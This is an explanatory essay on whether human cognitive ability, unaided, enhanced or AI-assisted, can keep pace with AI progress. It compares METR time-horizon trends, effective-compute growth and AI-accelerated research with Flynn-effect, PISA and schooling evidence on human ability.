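# Can Human Cognitive Ability Keep Pace with AI Under Ordinary Economic Incentives?

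## What would it mean for people to keep pace with machines?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do the kinds of mental work people do. As these machines improve, will human thinking ability, with or without technical help, grow as fast? Computer pioneers were writing about this question in 1960, and researchers still give opposite answers. They disagree partly about facts, such as how quickly AI systems improve or how much a drug could improve a healthy person's thinking, but much of the disagreement comes from using "human ability" and "keep pace" to mean different things.

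Human ability can refer to three things. *Unaided ability* is what a person can do by thinking, without AI or implanted devices. *Enhanced ability* is what a person can do after a lasting change to the brain or body, such as a drug, a genetic change or an implant. *Assisted ability* is what a person and an AI system can do together. The line between enhancement and assistance follows a distinction that *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) discusses. A calculator assists its user by doing the multiplication, which leaves the user's own arithmetic unchanged, while an enhancement alters how the person functions. The two categories can overlap, since an implant whose only job is a faster link to an AI system would belong to both.

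Keeping pace can also mean three things. People might stay at the same level as the machines. They might improve at the same rate, whatever the gap between them. Or they might still be needed, in the sense that the result would be worse without them. These can come apart even in a small case. Suppose a tax adviser and an AI system work through the same hundred hard cases at three dates (the figures are invented):

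| Correct answers out of 100 | Year 1 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Adviser alone, with an enhancement in year 2 | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| AI system alone | 20 | 80 | 95 |
| Adviser and AI system together | 65 | 90 | 95 |

By year 4 the adviser working alone, enhanced or not, has fallen behind the system on both level and growth. The adviser working with the system still beats the system alone by ten cases, so assisted ability has kept pace on level and the person is still needed. But the pair has gained 25 points while the system has gained 60, so assisted ability has fallen behind on growth. In year 6 the pair and the system score the same, so removing the adviser would not change the total. Assisted ability can nearly always match the machine in this weak sense, provided the person knows when to leave its answer alone. For assisted ability, the comparison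 that matters is between the pair and the machine alone.

### Why no single scale holds both

In the invented scores, the AI system gained four times as many points between years 1 and 4 as between years 4 and 6. But its mistakes fell to a quarter in both periods, from 80 to 20 and then from 20 to 5. The same answers can therefore be read as slowing or steady progress, depending on whether one counts points or mistakes. Comparing growth rates requires an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts. Saying "twice as able" requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. An ordinal scale only puts things in order.

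IQ, the best-known measure of human ability, is a ranking. Test makers convert raw scores so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 15 points. Only about two people in a hundred score above 130. According to *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, such scores are ordinal at best, so the ten points between 90 and 100 need not represent the same difference in ability as the ten between 130 and 140. In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, the psychologist Haier (2014) contrasts IQ points with inches and grams, which have a true zero. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. A general improvement in ability might not show up in IQ scores either, because test makers reset the average to 100 whenever they norm a test on a new sample.

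The ranking also has a ceiling. On a normal curve, an IQ of 200 would belong to one person in roughly 76 billion, about nine times the number of people alive. The highest score expected among living people is around 195, so a machine that outperformed everyone would have no meaningful IQ. IQ is also hard to apply to machines well below that level. Intelligence tests measure easily scored behaviours that go along with intelligence in people, and *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) objects that the tests assume a human taker, whereas a language model has had access to more old tests and practice material than anyone could memorise. A small gain on the human scale may also represent a large one for a machine, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that moves from 50 to 55.

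Researchers mostly track AI in other ways. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of problems scored by the percentage answered correctly. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that claims that a model has reached "human level" on a benchmark depend heavily on which humans took it. Often they are graduate students or whoever was easy to recruit. On one set of doctoral-level science questions, experts averaged about 70 per cent, and the models cited in the paper scored 85 to 88. On other tests in the paper's survey, the best AI agents reached only 50 to 70 per cent of human performance.

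Another measure is the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Hours have the advantage of a true zero. But because the measure is based on how long human experts take, it cannot show their own progress. If every programmer worked twice as fast, newly timed tasks would take half as long, and the AI system's horizon would halve even though the system had not changed. Cost per task comes closest to a common measure, since a person's time and a machine's use both have a price, but it cannot rank the two on work that only one of them can do.

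Romero and colleagues try to build a common scale by defining a problem's level as L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would solve it. With B = 10, a problem that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and a problem that one in a thousand can solve is at level 3. They take human results from five collections of tests, including the PISA school assessments, and have a language model estimate how the rest of the world would have done, so the levels are only as good as those estimates. Like IQ, the scale has a ceiling, which is just below level 10 with eight billion people and a base of 10.

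*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) abandons human calibration, arguing that any test whose difficulty depends on people or on current AI soon saturates or becomes circular. Its problems ask the solver to continue a sequence. Given Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, for instance, the solver has to find the rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The theoretical difficulty of an item is the smallest possible sum of the length in bits of a rule that produces the answer and the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps needed to run that rule. Each extra bit doubles the search effort, and the scale has a true zero. When twelve language models took a first version, their scores fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The test gives machines a proper scale, but people cannot be placed on it yet because all the examinees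 were language models.

The comparison also depends on how many people an AI system is measured against. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, distinguishes *AGI*, meaning AI about as capable as a person across most mental tasks, from *superintelligence*, which it measures against large organisations of people. An AI system could be well ahead of any one scientist but behind a university. The report tracks AI progress using *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Nobody has an equivalent figure for brains. Even for machines, effective compute measures an input, and the report leaves open whether its exponential growth brings exponential growth in ability, linear growth or something in between. For now, one can compare people and machines directly on particular tasks, and otherwise track each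 on its own measures.

### Ordinary economic incentives

The question assumes that *ordinary economic incentives* determine where money and effort go. These incentives are profit, wages, competition and career motives under present law. They influence an investor choosing between an AI company and an implant company, and a student wondering whether statistics is still worth learning. The term excludes any special effort to slow AI and any special subsidy for human enhancement. An international halt to AI research or a crash programme of public funding for human enhancement would change this condition, and might well change the answer.

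### From symbiosis to superintelligence

The idea of machines that strengthen human thought is about as old as AI. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote of "amplifying intelligence" in 1956, as IEEE's *Intelligence Amplification* recounts. Four years later, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership like that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to survive. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. Licklider had recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs.

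Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and predicted only a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main advances. Based on an Air Force study group's forecast, he allowed five years to develop this symbiosis and fifteen to use it, adding that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He also saw that people can remain necessary in an unenviable role. In some large control systems of his day, the operators mainly did the jobs that had proved impractical to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped".

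In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Engelbart (1962) proposed improving a whole system made up of a trained person, tools, language and methods of work. This is assisted ability, with habits and training included. Engelbart thought native intelligence was unlikely to be what limited a person's effectiveness, and saw no reason why a concerted effort should not bring gains like those in personal travel since the days of horseback and sailing ships. Those gains in travel came almost entirely from vehicles rather than from improvements in people's physical abilities. But Engelbart's programme needed funding, and the institute that carries on his work says in *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* that research and market forces went a very different way.

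The mathematician Irving John Good argued the opposite in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. In the resulting "intelligence explosion", human intelligence "would be left far behind". Until then, Good thought, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines working closely together, as when a chess player uses a computer as rough paper.

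Good also answered an early economic objection. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good granted that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but guessed that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. His reply shifts the comparison from the cost of matching human intelligence to the cost of exceeding it, which ordinary reproduction does little to achieve.

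*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vinge, lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biology. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably a much easier route than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. To encourage this work, he suggested admitting teams of humans and computers to chess tournaments. But he expected competition to drive automation forward regardless, because any country that banned an advance would let someone else have it first. He also thought the truly productive work was passing to an ever smaller elite. This further complicates the word "needed", because humanity may still be needed when most people are not.

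The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the routes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading guide *SRG 4*, he held that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, but thought brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain directly to a computer, were an unlikely path to superintelligence. He wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that even the genetic route would not let people "keep up with the machines", because hardware has much higher physical limits on information processing than brain tissue. It would make machines overtake people sooner, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. Bostrom still favoured enhancement, so that more competent people would oversee the change.

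### The present disagreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to AI development, answer "No" in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* Reversing Engelbart's comparison with transport, they argue that augmented people, with or without implants, could no more compete with a superintelligence than cyborg horses built with 1908 technology could have competed with the Model T. They add that smarter people might still help humanity out of the danger. The entrepreneur Elon Musk also expects AI to make people obsolete but, as Erler and Müller report, thinks people could avoid this by merging with it through brain-computer interfaces. Genewein and colleagues leave open how fast AI will advance, but point out that any tasks still requiring people would become bottlenecks, with growing pressure to automate them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor,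 who regard AI as a "normal technology", argue that human capability includes the tools people use and grows along with them, so they reject the picture of a fixed human racing an improving machine.

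## How fast are AI systems improving?

Effective compute grows from three sources. The computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the past decade, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Genewein and colleagues multiply the three factors (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25) and round down to about tenfold growth a year.

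The figure for algorithms measures how much less computation is needed each year to reach the same performance. The standard example is AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The computation needed to train a system that matches it has since fallen about threefold each year, mostly thanks to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. A newer estimate, for modern AI models, is sixfold a year, which would raise the product of the three factors to about 22. Genewein and colleagues therefore call their tenfold figure conservative, though they warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds. If tenfold growth lasted ten years, effective compute would rise ten-billion-fold. In principle, that would be enough to run ten billion copies of an AI system for each copy that can run today, which is more copies than there are people.

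Better hardware and algorithms also make existing AI abilities cheaper. Together, they cut the cost of a fixed job at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Since 2023, the prices customers pay for a fixed benchmark score have fallen even faster, by five to ten times a year on one estimate and thirteen on another, partly because suppliers compete. So even if the best systems stopped improving, people would still face ever cheaper copies of them.

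### The length of task that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability more directly through the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a curve fitted to their passes and failures gives the chance of success at each length:

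p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, had a 50 per cent horizon of almost 12 hours but an 80 per cent horizon of just over one hour.

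A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR times start each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do work that takes an experienced employee 12 hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. At the time, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 (95 per cent interval 107 to 161 days). In March METR fixed a statistical mistake, and the correction cut recent models' horizons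 by up to 20 per cent. The trend barely changed, and Poleg, who charts METR's results file, reports fitted doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results for newer models. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the doubling time at 3.6 months and says models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

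| Period and estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original estimate | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2019, results file of spring 2026 | 188 days | 3.8 times |
| Since 2023, results file of spring 2026 | 129 days | 7.1 times |
| Since 2024, estimate of January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Recent models, update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

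Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of tasks. On the older collection, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the line between them steeper. But on both collections, growth since 2023 is faster than the long-run rate. Sevenfold growth a year is a reasonable central figure, and METR's interval around its January estimate runs from about fivefold to elevenfold.

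### Why METR distrusts its longest estimates

By early 2026 the best models could do nearly every task in the collection. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged version as nearly saturated. Only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It estimated the times for the rest, and in its checks one estimate in five was off by more than a factor of four. Such errors inflate the top of the range of task lengths, because the longest estimates tend to be too high.

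There are so few long tasks that small choices in the analysis can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that leaving out the few publicly available tasks would cut that model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. In another check, the analyst replaced all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, because the fitted curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

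The growth rate is more certain than the horizons, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The check could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the trend.

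Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks' difficulty for AI systems hardly rises as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was about an hour, so models passed through this easier range during the period of fastest growth, which may explain some of the acceleration since 2023.

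### How far the trend extends beyond coding

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks whose results a program can check. AI companies can train their models most easily on such tasks, using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for each success. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none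 met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the time horizon predicted from benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's ratios imply that OpenAI's observed horizon was only about 12 minutes. That horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest.

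The exact size of this gap is uncertain, because Naam estimated the predicted horizons from a general index of benchmark scores rather than from METR's measurements. Critics have also suggested that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. But the index would have to be badly wrong to explain a thirtyfold difference. Growth of seven to ten times a year is therefore well supported for clearly specified software tasks, but much less so for the messy work that makes up most jobs.

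### Why ten times the compute need not mean ten times the ability

Between 2019 and early 2025, time horizons grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year and effective compute by a factor of about ten, so the horizon rose roughly with the square root of effective compute. Since 2023, a similar tenfold increase in effective compute has come with a sevenfold increase in the horizon. The relationship depends on how companies use their computers and which ability one measures.

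Researchers can predict some of this improvement with *scaling laws*, which are curves fitted to the performance of models trained with different amounts of compute. According to Genewein and colleagues, these laws have predicted performance very well over limited ranges, but the curves eventually flatten and some simple versions have broken down. If every further step in ability required ten times the compute of the last, exponential growth in compute would bring only steady progress. Companies also use some of the extra compute to serve customers, generate training data and run experiments, so not all of it goes into more capable models.

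### What could slow the trend

Of the factors behind AI progress, spending most clearly cannot keep growing at its present rate. Ten more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply yearly spending on hardware about 9,500 times, to far more than the world economy produces. If spending stopped rising, growth in effective compute would drop from about 11-fold a year to 4.5-fold, and probably further, because researchers need hardware to test new algorithms. For now, revenue is keeping up with spending. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 that the estimate covers.

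Chip factories and power stations also take years to build, which delays the growth in computing power that investment can buy. Genewein and colleagues still think current investment in energy and gigawatt-scale data centres makes a thousandfold increase in effective compute credible by about the end of the decade. They also discuss a shortage of good training data, which companies may be able to overcome by having models learn from their own attempts at tasks. This works best when a program can check the result, so it may do little to improve models' judgment.

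Research may get harder, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first and each later one takes more work. Some of the recent speed may also have come from a change that companies cannot repeat. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that horizons grew so quickly in 2024 and 2025 because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. That expansion would have to slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of their computing budgets, and the post's best guess was a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet.

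### AI at work on AI research

The strongest reason to expect faster growth is that AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projection is weakly supported because it rests on only a few months of data.

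METR investigated Anthropic's research from inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

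Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger boost to the researchers, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Effective compute depends on both hardware and algorithms. If hardware grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate. Had the two contributed equally, the contribution from algorithms would have to triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
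2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and hardware for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling progress on the same hardware then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at roughly its old rate. AI has to make up the difference, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

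Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure. But Cotra's figure depends heavily on the square-root assumption, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. Controlled evidence is still scarce. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial that randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times over the older model. The trial covered only one task, and its result was easy to measure.

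If the feedback behind Good's "intelligence explosion" occurs, growth could become *hyperbolic*, meaning that the growth rate rises as the systems improve. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Genewein and colleagues point out that such growth normally meets an obstacle and levels off into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows where that would happen for AI research. The best current models probably still need people to help with this research. In a summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found it substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

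Forecasters have nonetheless moved their dates earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the group's forecaster with the earliest dates had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. If the true speed-up there is near the bottom of METR's interval, at 1.3 times, these dates are probably too early.

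## Is human ability growing on its own, and how do the two rates compare?

For most of the twentieth century, each generation scored higher on intelligence tests than the one before, by about three IQ points a decade. This is called the *Flynn effect*, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Test makers keep resetting the average score to 100, which hides the rise. Researchers detect it by giving the same people an old and a new edition of a test and finding that they score lower on the new one, or by giving successive generations the same unchanged test.

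Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, pooled 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people from 1909 to 2013. Overall scores rose by 0.28 points a year. Gains were largest on tests of fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), at 0.41 points a year, and smallest on tests of crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge), at 0.21. At 0.28 points a year, the average would have risen by 29 points over the period, or almost two standard deviations, and the average person in 2013 would have outscored about 97 per cent of people in 1909.

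The long-run rise in IQ scores is the best evidence that unaided ability can grow without anyone trying to raise it. But scores took about 27 years to rise by half a standard deviation, and Pietschnig and Voracek found that the gains had shrunk in recent decades.

In several rich countries, scores have since levelled off or fallen. The most detailed evidence comes from Norway, where nearly all young men took a test at conscription. Average scores rose for men born up to 1975 and fell for those born later. Some researchers suspected a genetic decline, caused by less able parents having more children. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) tested this by comparing brothers. Younger brothers do not inherit worse genes than older ones, so a genetic decline would appear between families but not within them. Among men born between 1962 and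 1991, both the rise and the fall appeared within families.

*Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), a plain-language account by the same two economists, explains what they had to adjust for. Later-born sons usually score a little below their older brothers, and the brothers of a top scorer tend to be closer to the average. Men without scores became more common towards the end of the period and tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw averages probably understated the decline. After these adjustments, the trend within families matched the trend between them. This counts against explanations based on genes or anything else that differs only between families. It does not identify what changed in upbringing, schooling or daily life, but a decline with environmental causes could in principle be reversed.

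Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Conscripts' scores in Denmark and Finland also rose and then fell, according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026). ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber?* reports that scores fell over 13 years among 394,378 American adults who answered questions from an open-source test, although the kind of people taking it may have changed.

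Older Europeans' scores on cognitive tests are still rising. SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* describes a 2026 study of more than 128,000 people aged 50 and over in 22 countries. Between 2005 and 2022, the number of animals they could name in a minute rose by the equivalent of about 4 IQ points a decade. Immediate recall of a word list improved by 3.2 points a decade, and basic arithmetic by less than 1 point. The gains shrank considerably once the researchers adjusted for the later groups being slightly younger and better educated. Someone aged 65 in 2022 was at school in the 1960s, so part of the gain may come from improvements in schooling at that time.

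### Why a higher score may not mean greater general ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists attribute this to a common factor called general ability, or *g*, which they estimate from the correlations between tests. If people improve only at certain kinds of question, their total score can rise while *g* stays the same.

The size of the Flynn effect is a reason to doubt that ability has risen as much as IQ scores have. By the norms of 2013, the average person of 1909 would have had an IQ of about 71. That would put nearly half the population of 1909 below 70, the usual cut-off for intellectual disability, which is implausible.

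The Norwegian armed forces have given conscripts the same three tests since 1954. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) found that the rise in scores up to 1993 came mainly from one test, in which conscripts complete a pattern of figures. The later fall came from the other two, on words and on numerical reasoning. Neither change reflected a shift in general ability. An unchanged test can also become harder over time, because some of its words go out of date and people who calculate with digital tools get less practice at arithmetic.

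American results are similar. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, analysed the scores of 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, on three successive editions of the same intelligence test between 1957 and 1999. Scores on practical tasks such as arranging blocks rose more than their link with general ability (*g*) predicted, and scores on verbal tasks rose less. If only *g* had risen, the parts of the test most closely tied to it would have gained the most.

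In Austria, IQ test scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different abilities weakened. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* treats the weaker correlations as a decline in *g*. Giangrande and colleagues warn that weaker correlations do not by themselves show that average general ability fell.

Some researchers call gains of this kind "hollow". Others reply that uneven gains are to be expected, because better living conditions allow people to specialise. A narrow gain still matters for the comparison with AI, since people who have become better at abstract patterns can do more than their grandparents could, but it does not show that people are getting better at thinking in general. Gains on AI benchmarks raise a similar doubt, because companies train models on the kinds of problem the benchmarks contain.

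Falling scores need the same caution, though some are harder to dismiss. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, found a decline in reasoning with figures on a test that measured the same ability throughout. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a newer meta-analysis of more than 3,000 score changes between 1909 and 2025, found that scores changed by −0.11 to +0.30 points a year, depending on the ability. But many of the tests did not measure quite the same thing from one period to another, which limits what the trends can show.

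### Skills at school and in adult life

School tests measure more practical skills. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the PISA assessments of 15-year-olds. About 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. The OECD reports that average reading scores across its members fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025 and mathematics scores by 22, to the lowest levels PISA has recorded. Science scores were stable between 2022 and 2025 after a long decline.

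Scores within a country have a standard deviation of very roughly 100 points. On that scale, the fall in reading is equivalent to about four IQ points and the fall in mathematics to about three. Students lost about as much on these tests in ten years as the Flynn effect used to add to IQ scores over the same length of time.

The OECD's announcement equates the fall in reading with about a year and a half of learning. The full chapter, *Student performance in PISA 2025*, gives reason to distrust such conversions. Students gain about 20 points a year on average at around age 15, but country estimates range from around 10 in Serbia to around 25 in the United Kingdom.

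Part of the decline may be due to lower effort. In most countries, students reported trying less hard on the test than students had in 2018 or 2022. The share of "hasty readers", who answer very simple reading questions quickly and wrongly, rose from almost 7 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2025. Reading scores fell most in the later sections of the test, and longer texts caused particular difficulty. If students are just as inattentive outside the test, the decline is a real loss of skill. The lower scores are weaker evidence that students have become less able to reason when they try.

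Future researchers are likely to come disproportionately from the top students, whose scores have held up better than the average. In science, the best-performing tenth have scored about the same since 2006, while the weakest tenth have fallen to their lowest level yet. In mathematics, the score needed to reach the top tenth fell by 5 points between 2022 and 2025, while the average fell by 9.

Adults show a similar pattern. The OECD tested people aged 16 to 65 in 27 countries and economies between 2011 and 2017, and again in 2022 and 2023. According to the OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed*, the results moved as follows:

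| Countries and economies where the average | Rose | Did not change significantly | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 2 | 14 | 11 |
| Numeracy | 8 | 12 | 7 |

Only Finland and Denmark improved in literacy. In most countries, literacy fell among the lowest-scoring tenth of adults and rose among the highest-scoring tenth (OECD, 2024). Ageing and migration may explain part of the decline, because older adults and immigrants score lower on average. The OECD also revised some questions and moved the test to tablets, so small changes in scores may not reflect changes in ability. Adults in the second round had more years of education than those in the first, but this did not make up for the losses.

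### What a year of schooling adds

Education is nonetheless the best-supported way of raising test scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates covering more than 600,000 people. People who stay in education longer tend to score higher to begin with, so the studies used three methods to separate the effect of schooling from that difference:

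- Some studies compared people who had similar scores in childhood but went on to different amounts of education. Each extra year added about 1.2 IQ points.
- When governments raised the school-leaving age, researchers compared people educated before and after the change. An extra year added about 2.1 points. In Norway, which introduced such a reform district by district in the 1960s, the estimate was 3.7.
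- Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school are nearly the same age but a full school year apart. The extra year added about 5.2 points.

The largest estimate is the least certain guide to adult ability, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that had followed those children into adulthood. The smallest estimate may be too high because childhood tests are imprecise. People who go on to university tend to have been abler than their childhood scores suggested, and some of that difference is wrongly counted as an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this and for a second measurement problem in data on Britons born in 1970. The estimated effect of a year of higher education fell to 0.4 points, and the first two years seemed to add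 slightly more than later ones.

Most of the studies used individual tests, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not say whether schooling raises general ability or only particular skills. They also found no good evidence on whether the gains from successive years add up. If they do, at two points each, a country could keep up two-thirds of the old Flynn effect by adding a year to everyone's education every decade. That would soon become very expensive, since after fifty years people would start work five years later.

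### More researchers, each with more to learn

Humanity's total thinking can grow even if no individual improves, because more people can do the work. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020. That is roughly 3.4 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues' own average for 1930 to 2015 is 4.3 per cent, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use 4 per cent.

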